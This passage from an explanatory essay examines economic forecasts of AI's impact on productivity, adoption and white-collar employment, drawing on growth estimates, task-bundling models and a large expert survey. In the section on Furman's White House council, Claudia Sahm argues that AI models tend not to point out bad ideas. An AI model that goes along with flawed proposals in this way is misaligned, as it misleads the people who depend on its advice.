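Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. He thought even that might be too high, because the experiments behind the estimate covered tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same method in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got a central estimate of about 0.7 points a year, ten times as much, because they read the evidence as supporting higher inputs. The illustrative values below show how moderate changes to three inputs can produce a tenfold difference, with labour's share of costs held constant.

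| Input changed | Work exposed | Worth automating | Labour saving | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Acemoglu) | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 points |
| Exposure | 60% | 23% | 27% | 0.20 points |
| Share worth automating | 20% | 50% | 27% | 0.14 points |
| Labour saving | 20% | 23% | 40% | 0.10 points |
| All three | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.64 points |

No single change brings the estimate close to Aghion and Bunel's. Exposure makes the largest difference here, but the share of tasks worth automating is the hardest to defend as a constant, because it depends on the price of AI and on the amount of software that firms have built around it. A 23% figure from computer vision is weak evidence of how many legal or accounting tasks will be worth automating in 2034.

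Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate, of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, by assuming that AI would match the gains from the computer boom around 2000 or from electricity in the 1920s. Electricity's gains came about forty years after the first power stations. The precedent therefore supports a high estimate if AI is about to enter its equivalent of the 1920s, and a low one if it is still in its equivalent of the 1880s.

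The 2024 calculation is now mainly of historical interest, and Acemoglu has become less sceptical. *AI's Economic Reckoning*, a Washington Post newsletter (Guggenheim, July 2026), reported that he thought 10% job displacement within a decade was likely. His quoted claim, that 10% of tasks or jobs "can be done by AI" within ten years, is weaker because it is about capability, not displacement.

Either way, 10% is about double the 4.6% of work in the earlier calculation. With the same cost saving as in that calculation, AI would add about 0.14 percentage points to annual growth. Acemoglu said AI's acceleration in late 2025 and early 2026 was a surprise, especially in coding. But he still called Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs unrealistic, and said that even 10% would be hugely disruptive.

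### What the adoption figures measure

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that AI has gained users faster than most technologies in history. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a personal computer was expensive and a chatbot can be free, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much people valued either one. They also note that the 40% translated into only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. By hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer.

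High adoption figures can include a lot of light use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that included software for transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

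Later surveys show more use. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports that 62% of Americans were using AI at home or at work in May 2026. About a quarter of these users, or roughly 15% of all Americans, used it every day. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts use at work at 41% in November 2025. Since then, two of the three surveys that the Stanford lab follows have moved towards 50%, while the third shows a decline.

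Figures for businesses vary more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 88% of surveyed organisations for 2025. Much of the gap comes from who is in the sample. The Census survey counts a two-person café and a national bank as one firm each. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weighted firms by employment, the share rose from 18% to 32%. Knowledge-intensive industries, such as finance and professional services, were well ahead of the rest.

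The growth of business use is harder to measure. Allen reports that it rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. Two months later, the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in "any of its business functions", so figures from before and after the change are not comparable (Federal Reserve, 2026). Firms' plans had predicted use well in the first half of 2025. Around the turn of the year, they implied that 22% of firms would be using AI within six months, but use had not passed 20% by early May 2026. In a survey of executives from May to July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that a net 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

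These counts don't show whether a firm has reorganised its work. A bank counts as an adopter whether its staff use a chatbot to polish emails or it has rebuilt its loan department around AI. The few available measures of how extensively AI is used suggest that the first kind of adopter is much more common. Somerstep and colleagues, whose usage data are old, found that AI was used in at least three quarters of tasks in only 0.4% of occupations. *Three Years to Everywhere*, by scenarica, reports that a February 2026 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that 69% of firms used AI, but more than 80% of those firms saw no measurable effect on productivity. Executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

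The figures on working hours are the hardest to reconcile with the slow view. Nielsen reports in *AI Use in the Real World* that American workers were using AI for about 5.2% of their hours in early 2026, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands. Even from the top of the 2024 range, 3.5%, that is an increase of about half in eighteen months. Growth at that rate would take the share above 50% by early 2035. The two estimates may not be fully comparable, adoption usually slows after the most eager users have taken up a technology, and using AI for an hour doesn't mean that an hour of work has been automated. But for most office work to have barely changed by the mid-2030s, this growth would have to slow or most of the use would have to remain superficial.

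### An experiment with German tax advisers

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested what employers plan to do when they learn that more of their staff's work could be automated. They emailed Germany's registered tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 and received 1,736 usable responses, mostly from small firms. Each adviser estimated how much of the core work of four occupations technology could already automate. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group of advisers expert estimates from a government research institute: 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors.

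Nearly all the advisers had guessed too low. Those who saw the estimates for all four occupations raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. This change in beliefs had no detectable effect on their plans to hire or dismiss staff over the next three years, or on the number of vacancies they advertised. It raised expected revenue growth by 1.6 percentage points, expected profit growth by 2.6 and expected wage growth by only 0.3. The advisers also became about 5 percentage points more likely to plan training, up from 76%.

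Tax clerks are a clear example of how workers can stay in demand even when technology can do their tasks. By the institute's estimate, existing technology could do every one of their core tasks, yet in 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk. Some clients still hand over a year's receipts in a shoebox, and when the researchers asked why firms still hired clerks, advisers often said that clients wanted personal explanations and confidentiality.

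The experiment changed employers' beliefs about technology but gave them no new technology to use. An adviser who has just read that software could do a clerk's work may act differently after watching it do that work for a month. Brüll and colleagues also found that firms already using AI regularly planned fewer dismissals but also less hiring. If that pattern lasted, employment could shrink as people retired, without mass layoffs.

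German tax advice is also unusually protected from competition. A government schedule fixes many of the fees, and the law reserves certain filings for licensed advisers, so a start-up with no clerks cannot simply undercut everyone else. Marketing agencies and software companies have much less protection from such rivals. Second Thoughts points out that a few fast adopters could take customers from slower firms, in which case the pace of change would depend more on how quickly new companies can replace established ones than on how quickly established ones can reorganise.

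## The case that jobs will change more than they disappear

Many labour economists, including David Autor of MIT and Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, doubt that AI will eliminate most office jobs even if companies adopt it quickly. Three others, Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, argue in *Messy Jobs* (2026) that machines struggle with the messy parts of work, such as judgement, coordination and taking responsibility.

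A Carnegie Endowment analysis reduces the wider debate to two questions: when AI will reliably do many work tasks, and how strong the forces creating new jobs are. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends mainly on the first. Garicano is willing to assume Amodei is right about the technology, but still denies that the jobs will disappear.

### Why employers can't always split a job

Exposure scores treat a job as a list of tasks. One of the big open questions in Autor's lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics* (2026), is whether that is enough or whether economists need a richer idea of what a job is.

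In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano calls a job a weak bundle if an employer can cheaply split off the tasks that AI can do, and a strong bundle if doing so is expensive. Bookkeeping clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, which software can do separately. An accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit that a bank will rely on, and carries the legal risk. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by 5% for accountants and auditors through 2034 and fall by 6% for bookkeeping clerks. These figures are projections, so they illustrate the distinction but don't confirm it.

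A bundle can be strong because nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need. Someone who calls about a small bug may turn out to have a serious problem with their account. Wu visited a Chinese customer service firm that had used a specialised AI model for two years and still needed people. Passing calls between AI and staff was possible, but a senior manager said "the coordination cost would be too high". Tasks also belong together when doing one makes a person better at another, as when a lawyer who has met the client notices more in the contract. And if AI drafts a document that a person signs, it may be hard to tell which of them caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want someone to be accountable for all of it.

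Jobs made up of well-defined, checkable tasks have the least protection. In a talk at Princeton, Garicano said that the price of such tasks collapses once AI can do them, unless growing demand, regulation or a preference for human workers protects the job. Much programming work consists of such tasks.

Firms may also automate steps that people do better, because passing work between people and AI is costly. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a series of steps and find that this can happen when AI also does the steps around the one in question. Suppose AI reads an invoice, a clerk chooses the account to charge, and AI files the entry. Even if the clerk chooses better than AI would, the firm will let AI do all three steps if waiting for the clerk costs more than fixing a few extra mistakes. Demirer and colleagues report that existing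 automation fits this prediction, with AI more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

When customers became able to book flights online, travel agents lost the part of their work that was easy to separate from the rest. Employment fell and is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The remaining agents moved towards luxury trips and planning fees, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano sees this as automation removing the weak part of the job and leaving the strong part. But most of the jobs did disappear, and some of the rise in average pay may only reflect lower-paid agents leaving.

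### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory describes processes in which one bad part can ruin everything else. It is named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas thinks most real work is at least somewhat like such a process, since nobody wants a programmer whose code only partially works.

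Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The qualities of the tasks multiply, and a machine can take over some of them. Imagine a lawyer who checks documents and plans strategy, and suppose for simplicity that the quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it:

quality of the service = quality of checking × quality of strategy

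If the lawyer splits the day equally between checking documents and strategy, the quality of the service is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If AI takes over the checking at a quality of 0.5, the lawyer can spend all day on strategy, and the quality rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The service is twice as good, even though AI checks documents no better than the lawyer did. If AI's checking later improves to 0.9, any improvement in strategy is worth almost twice as much as before, because it is multiplied by 0.9 instead of 0.5.

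Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It can raise workers' income when AI automates only part of a job, so exposure scores will overstate displacement wherever tasks depend on each other in this way. This dependence also suggests that automation may come in jumps. Automating one task changes what a firm gains by automating the next, so a firm may wait and then adopt several tools at once, even if AI improves smoothly.

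Better service doesn't guarantee better pay for everyone who provides it. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes work by Autor and Neil Thompson in which the effect on wages and employment depends on whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine entries, the remaining problems require more expertise. Fewer people qualify, so wages can rise while employment falls. If AI takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, and employment may rise while wages fall. People in the same occupation can also fare differently. In the model in Freund and Mann's *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, the remaining tasks become more important, which helps workers who are good at them.

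### When cheaper work creates more work

In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans points out that lawyers with 90% of their work automated may instead have less to do, so firms would need fewer of them. The outcome depends largely on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose labour is the whole cost of producing software, and AI halves the labour needed for each unit. If producers pass on the full saving, the price halves too. Employment compared with its old level is then:

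employment = labour per unit × units sold = 0.5 × 0.5^(−elasticity) = 0.5^(1 − elasticity)

The last column below shows what happens if labour is only half the cost and other costs per unit stay the same, so that the price falls by a quarter.

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold, labour the whole cost | Employment, labour the whole cost | Employment, labour half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 71% | 58% |
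| 1 | 200% | 100% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141% | 77% |

Employment grows if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 when labour is the whole cost, or above about 2.4 when labour is half the cost. The calculation assumes that AI costs nothing, wages stay the same, the elasticity is the same at every price, and nothing else changes demand. It also assumes that competition makes companies pass the saving on to customers. If a software company kept the saving as profit and didn't lower its price, it would sell no more than before and need half as many programmers.

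Larger productivity gains magnify the effect in either direction. If AI removed 90% of the labour, as in Amodei's example, and labour was the only cost, employment would fall to 32% of its old level at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise to 316% at 1.5. An elasticity estimated from small price cuts may not hold for one that large, because customers may run out of uses for more software.

When demand grows slowly, automation can shrink employment, as it did in farming. Farming employed 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% today, because people buy relatively little extra food as they get richer and food gets cheaper. By contrast, Wladawsky-Berger (2024) notes that the number of bank tellers in the United States rose from 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 by 2010, even though the country had about 400,000 cash machines by then. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them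 in cities. Teller numbers have fallen since then, as customers have moved to online banking.

The elasticity for software is uncertain. Gans includes it among six questions that a jobs forecast should answer, but gives no figure. The number of programmers grew for decades while better tools made code cheaper, which would fit an elasticity above 1, but computers also became cheaper and more common, which would have increased demand for software anyway. The elasticity probably also varies by product. A hospital with a long list of tools it could never afford might order many more at half the price, whereas almost every large employer already has payroll software and doesn't need a second system.

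Demand matters most in occupations whose tasks are easy to separate. In a formal model by Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), AI replaces labour in these "weak-bundle" occupations once demand is inelastic enough. In "strong-bundle" occupations, whose tasks are hard to separate, AI improves the work without replacing the worker.

### New tasks

Technology can also create new kinds of work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Autor and several co-authors estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

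AI creates some of the new work. A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs someone to monitor the AI, and Gans notes that the hospital could give this work to its doctors or create a specialist post. A bank that uses AI to assess loans faces the same choice. A study that assumes job descriptions stay the same would miss much of the effect on workers.

The historical record is good evidence that AI will create some new tasks for people, but weaker evidence that it will create enough of them in time. The new kinds of work behind Autor's 60% figure took 78 years to accumulate, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates suggest that new tasks have lagged behind automation in recent decades. The people who lose work also may not get the new jobs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that bundling tasks can protect a top job while eliminating the less expert job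 that used to include the automated task.

### What if AI can do the rest of the job?

These arguments assume that people keep some work they do better than AI, and the main objection is that AI may take over that work too. Suppose AI learns to plan the lawyer's strategy as well as check documents, both at a quality of 0.9. The service is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 without the lawyer and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with one. The firm used to need a lawyer to offer the service at all, but now the lawyer adds only 0.09, which limits what the firm will pay. Gans accepts that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible alternative. Higher demand for software would not save programmers' jobs if AI wrote the extra software, and new tasks would not provide work for people if AI did those tasks.

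Garicano replies that organisations need people for reasons other than skill. A construction contract may set a completion date but not cover what happens if the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Somebody has to decide who goes first, and the one who has to wait is more likely to accept the decision if whoever made it can be sued or sacked for getting it wrong. A supplier also trusts a manager's word partly because the manager has a reputation to lose. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle gain this kind of standing, but the licences, company registries and courts that support it for people took centuries to build.

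This is a good reason to expect some people to stay in charge, but a weaker reason to expect many of them to. A rule that an accountant must sign every audit doesn't limit how many audits one accountant may sign. If AI does the underlying work well, the number of jobs depends on how much work one person can responsibly check.

Imas looks for future jobs in work where customers want a person involved, such as teaching, care, hospitality and live performance. People can spend more on these as AI makes other things cheaper. Imas and Graelin Mandel found experimentally that the extra amount people will pay for something exclusive falls by half when a machine made it. Garicano thinks only some of the jobs will be in such work, and expects more of them in management and AI-assisted office work. He concedes that labour's share of income may fall and that AI is disrupting junior careers.

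### Furman's council of ten

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from mid-2013 to the beginning of 2017, when it had about 35 staff. In October 2026 he said that if he had to choose between 20 of them and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI, as Irwin (2026) reports in *AI economic research is getting really good*. After former colleagues objected, Furman (2026) went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, writing on 1 November that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council did under him.

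Furman's reasoning is close to Garicano's. As chair of the council, Furman spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress and talking to other economists. In an earlier job there, under President Clinton, he mostly analysed data and wrote memos and drafts. He thinks AI directed by senior people could do 95% of that earlier job. He does not think seniority decides who is safe. In his view, junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, are probably safer than some senior economists at his old council, because the junior staff run meetings and build coalitions.

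If ten people can do the work of 35, the White House would have to demand three and a half times as much work to keep all 35 busy. Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in Donald Trump's first term, says something like this happened when he built AI tools at two federal offices. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Mulligan found economists worked better and faster, which increased demand for their work so much that the offices needed more of them. Neither account is a measurement, since Furman is judging what AI could have done in the past and Mulligan is reporting his own experience.

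Claudia Sahm, who used to work for Furman at the council, thinks he is counting the wrong thing. She argues in a Bloomberg column, summarised in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), that the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas. In the 1960s the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote a memo there opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs, and he often called the memo the most valuable thing he had ever done. Sahm says AI models tend not to point out bad ideas, while economists on loan from universities can say no with little risk because they have jobs outside the White House to return to. Developers might train AI to be more critical, but it would still lack that independence.

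Furman worries about replacing junior staff. He told Bloomberg that the biggest risk may be that AI undermines how people learn the jobs that remain, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's report *Бывший экономист Белого дома Фурман предрек замену экономистов на ИИ* (2026). He credits his career to his intensive work as a junior and to the mentorship of Stiglitz and Janet Yellen. Arrow argued about sixty years ago that people learn by trying to solve problems. *A Nobel economist figured out 60 years ago that people learn best* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta now sees AI as a threat to that kind of learning.

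Individual employers have little reason to train juniors whose work AI could do. A law firm that does so pays the whole cost, and a rival can hire the juniors once they are useful. If every firm cuts junior posts to save money, they could find ten or fifteen years later that there are too few experienced lawyers to hire. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, speculates about "a disaster waiting to happen", in which AI might by then be producing the ideas itself, with too few young experts to replace the old ones.

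## What surveys of experts find

The forecasts described so far come mostly from people who chose to publish them. Surveys also include people who didn't, and collect numerical forecasts of the same outcomes from everyone. The most detailed survey is by Karger and colleagues, who questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average to complete, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

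Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by the end of 2030. They then forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, both unconditionally and under each scenario. For the main outcomes they also gave a range, with a 10% chance that the true figure would fall below it and a 10% chance that it would fall above it.

### Three scenarios for 2030

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
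|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Customer service | AI resolves most complaints, alongside staff | AI could replace nearly the whole team | No human agent, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any American home as fast as most people | Do it in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |
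| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The other groups gave similar answers. On average, superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a probability of 12.6%, AI experts 16.1% and the public 18.1%. Individual economists differed from one another much more than the groups did. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 60% or higher, and another quarter gave it less than 17%.

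The 14% is the chance respondents gave the rapid scenario as a whole, not the chance that AI will outperform every freelance programmer by 2030. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing the scenario that best matched the world. Respondents then estimated the chance that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. If AI could do all software work but robots still struggled in unfamiliar kitchens, the panel might well choose "moderate". So an economist could be confident that AI will overtake programmers and still give the rapid scenario a low probability.

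Respondents also saw an earlier panel's answers before giving their own. In June 2025, that panel's experts had averaged 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists gave almost the same figure for moderate, which may reflect anchoring, but were clearly more sceptical about rapid progress.

### Growth, participation and unemployment

The table below shows each group's median forecasts. The first number in each cell is unconditional, and the second assumes the rapid scenario. For comparison, growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. At the start of 2025, participation was 62.6% and unemployment was 4%.

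| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.4% / 3.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% / 3.5% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 3.0% / 4.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.0% / 59.3% | 61.3% / 60.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 62.0% / 60.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% / 55.0% | 59.7% / 54.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 60.0% / 58.0% |
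| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% / 6.0% | 4.8% / 7.0% | 4.6% / 6.0% | 4.3% / 5.4% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% / 6.0% | 5.0% / 8.0% | 5.0% / 5.7% | 4.8% / 6.0% |

The 2030 forecasts are a poor guide to what respondents think very capable AI would do. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the forecasts of growth and participation stop at the beginning of that year, so most of the rapid scenario's effects could come later.

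The 2050 forecasts avoid this problem but are still modest. The median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year, even nearly twenty years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, the economy grows by 15.4% in 2030 alone.

Unemployment changes little in these forecasts because it counts only people who are looking for work. People who stop looking lower the participation rate instead. About 60% of adults had a job at the start of 2025. In the economists' rapid scenario, multiplying the median forecasts for participation and for the share of the labour force in work gives roughly 52% by 2050 (0.55 × 0.94).

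Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment by 2030 is near the upper limit of what the economists considered plausible. The median economist saw a one-in-ten chance of unemployment above 7.8% in 2030, or above 9.9% in the rapid scenario. The AI experts' figure for the rapid scenario was 10.8%.

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the rapid scenario's fall in participation to AI, and put this at around 10 million lost jobs. They subtract the participation rate economists forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario (55.0%) from the rate in the slow scenario (59.2%). The difference of 4.2 percentage points, applied to about 270 million Americans aged 16 or over, is 11 million people, which they round down. Some of these people may stop working by choice rather than lose their jobs, since a few respondents expected AI to make society so rich that people would choose not to work.

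The subtraction also assumes that AI does not affect labor force participation in the slow scenario. The Congressional Budget Office projects participation of about 62.2% in 2050, according to Karger and colleagues' summary of the survey. The economists' forecast for the slow scenario is three points lower, so something other than rapid AI explains much of their pessimism.

The economists forecast growth of 2.5% for 2025–29, which is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Most of those forecasts were close to 2%. When economists explained why capable AI would not raise growth further, they most often cited the slow spread of earlier technologies such as electricity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

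Economists' forecasts for the use of AI are cautious too. Without assuming a particular scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of working hours at the start of 2030. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast was 24.2%. The share was 5.2% in early 2026, and if it kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach about 15% by early 2030, well above the 10.1% forecast.

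The economists expected faster AI progress to make the typical household richer while concentrating wealth. In the rapid scenario, median household income reaches $100,000 in 2050 at 2023 prices, compared with about $93,000 in the unconditional forecast. The richest tenth of households own 80% of wealth, up from 71.2% in 2023. Workers' share of output falls from 55.5% to 45%.

The groups disagreed more about policy than about the economy. Among the public, 57.1% supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with only 13.7% of economists. Economists' most popular policy was retraining, which 71.8% supported, but they expected it to raise participation by only about one percentage point by 2030 in the rapid scenario.

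### Forecasts for office work

In their unconditional forecast, the economists expected white-collar employment to rise from 20.4% of the labour force in 2025 to 21.0% in 2030 and 22.0% in 2050. In the rapid scenario, they expected it to reach the same 21.0% in 2030 but fall to 20.0% by 2050. AI experts and superforecasters expected larger falls in that scenario, to 18% and 16% respectively.

Karger and colleagues used an unusual definition of "white-collar" that covers everyone employed in the information, finance, and professional and business services industries. It includes a cleaner on a bank's staff but not an accountant at a hospital.

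A steady share of a shrinking labour force also means fewer white-collar workers. In 2025, 62.6% of adults were in the labour force and 20.4% of those were white-collar workers, or 12.8% of all adults. In the rapid scenario for 2050, 55% of adults are in the labour force and 20% of those are white-collar workers, or 11% of all adults. In a population of the same size, there would be about six white-collar workers for every seven today.

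Manual work does worse in these forecasts. The share of the labour force in manufacturing, construction and mining falls from 12.7% to 8% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, probably because that scenario includes very capable robots. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which excludes such robots, knowledge workers lose instead. So which workers lose most from advanced AI depends heavily on how soon capable robots arrive.

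Karger and colleagues also asked each respondent to rank ten of 43 occupational groups by how fast their employment would grow from 2025 to 2030. Most economists expected growth for health professionals and care workers, and decline for clerks, machine operators and assemblers. The share of economists expecting an occupation to grow had almost no correlation with the occupation's exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues. The change in economists' answers when they assumed rapid progress was also nearly unrelated to exposure.

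One reason is that economists expected jobs to shrink in some occupations, such as assembly, where a language model could speed up little of the work. The test was also weak, because 69 economists each ranked ten groups, which gives only about 16 rankings per group.

### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace people. If he is right, sceptical economists would move close to Amodei's view once they had convincing evidence of rapid progress; otherwise, they could accept that evidence and still forecast growth of 3%.

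Karger and colleagues tested this claim by splitting up the variance of the forecasts. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, as the average squared distance from their mean. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit a probability curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, both unconditionally and for the rapid scenario.
2. Use those two curves, and the probability the economist gave to the rapid scenario, to work out what the economist must expect if progress is not rapid. This merges the slow and moderate scenarios into one case.
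3. Pool all the economists' curves into a single distribution.
4. Divide the variance of that distribution into four parts, according to whether it comes from one person's uncertainty or from disagreement between people, and whether it concerns the pace of AI or the outcome at a given pace.

The paper illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. The table compares this pair with the real economists.

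| Share of total variance | Imaginary pair, 2030 growth | Economists, 2030 growth | Economists, 2050 participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome at a given pace | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome at a given pace | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the pace | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

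For the imaginary pair, disagreement about the pace matters more than disagreement about its effects, as Cunningham would predict. For the real economists it hardly matters at all. The last row comes from this formula:

disagreement about pace = variance of the probabilities × (average growth if rapid − average growth if not)²

The two forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress, 0.4 and 0.1, have a variance of 0.0225. Weighting each forecaster by the probability they give each case, their average growth forecasts are 7.6% if progress is rapid and 2.24% if it isn't, a gap of 5.36 points. Multiplying the variance by the square of that gap gives about 0.65, which is 11% of the total variance of 6.05.

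The middle half of the surveyed economists gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%, and the published variances imply that it would add only about one percentage point to growth. Two economists at the ends of that range who agreed on everything else would have growth forecasts only 0.13 percentage points apart. The middle half of the actual forecasts ran from 2.0% to 3.0%, so most of the disagreement must come from something other than the probability of rapid progress.

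A simpler comparison gives the same result. Economists who considered rapid progress more likely than their colleagues did had a median forecast of 60% for participation in 2050, compared with 58% for the rest. The first figure should be lower if expecting rapid progress made economists pessimistic about work. Forecasts differed much more between economists who disagreed about the effects of rapid progress. Those who thought it would raise growth to at least 5% by 2030 expected participation of 46.6% in 2050 under the rapid scenario, while the others expected 58%, but the first group included only 15 economists.

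So Cunningham's claim does not hold for these economists. But the paper's conclusion, that experts disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI, is stronger than its results justify. Suppose one economist expects growth of 1.5% because the population is ageing, another expects 2.5%, and both think AI will make no difference. The method counts their dispute as disagreement about the outcome at a given pace of AI progress, although it has nothing to do with AI. Of the 16.1% in that row, 10.5 points come from the merged slow and moderate case and only 5.6 from the rapid scenario.

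Merging the two slower scenarios also hides some disagreement about pace. Economists at the quartiles gave the slow scenario probabilities of 17% and 60%. But the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so this 43-point gap in probability changes expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little to support Cunningham's claim.

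Karger and colleagues acknowledge two further problems that could favour Cunningham's view. Each scenario bundles office work with robotics, so two people assuming "rapid" progress may imagine different capabilities. The categories are also coarse, so one person may picture AI that barely qualifies as rapid while another pictures something far more advanced. In both cases, the method would record a disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. The respondents' written explanations suggest that they mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Misunderstandings of this kind would have to account for about half of the 16.1% to reverse the result for 2030 growth.

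Another limit is that the survey displayed a graph of past data beside each question, which may have pulled forecasts towards the historical trend and reduced the expected effect of rapid progress. The formula squares that effect. If economists had expected rapid progress to add five percentage points to growth instead of one, the same differences in their probabilities would have produced 25 times as much variance.

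The survey also included few people with extreme views about the pace of AI progress. Even among its AI experts, the middle half put the probability of rapid progress between 5% and 20%. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, by contrast, think there is about a 50% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Cunningham may well be right that pace is a large part of the dispute between those forecasters and most economists. But agreeing on pace would leave much of it unresolved, because economists who assume rapid progress still forecast far lower growth than in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

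### Who answered, and when

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 121 of them (2.5%) are in the final sample. They invited Nobel laureates and other prominent economists as a separate group, but only two of these took part and are in the final sample. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than everyone invited. Of those who took part, 26% had more than twenty years of experience, compared with 57% of those invited.

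To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to economists from underrepresented groups. This had a large effect on the survey's best-known result, lowering the economists' median forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%. It also lowered the unconditional forecast from 60% to 58.3%. The 95% confidence interval around the 55% runs from 50% to 59%, so the median can be placed little more precisely than somewhere in the fifties.

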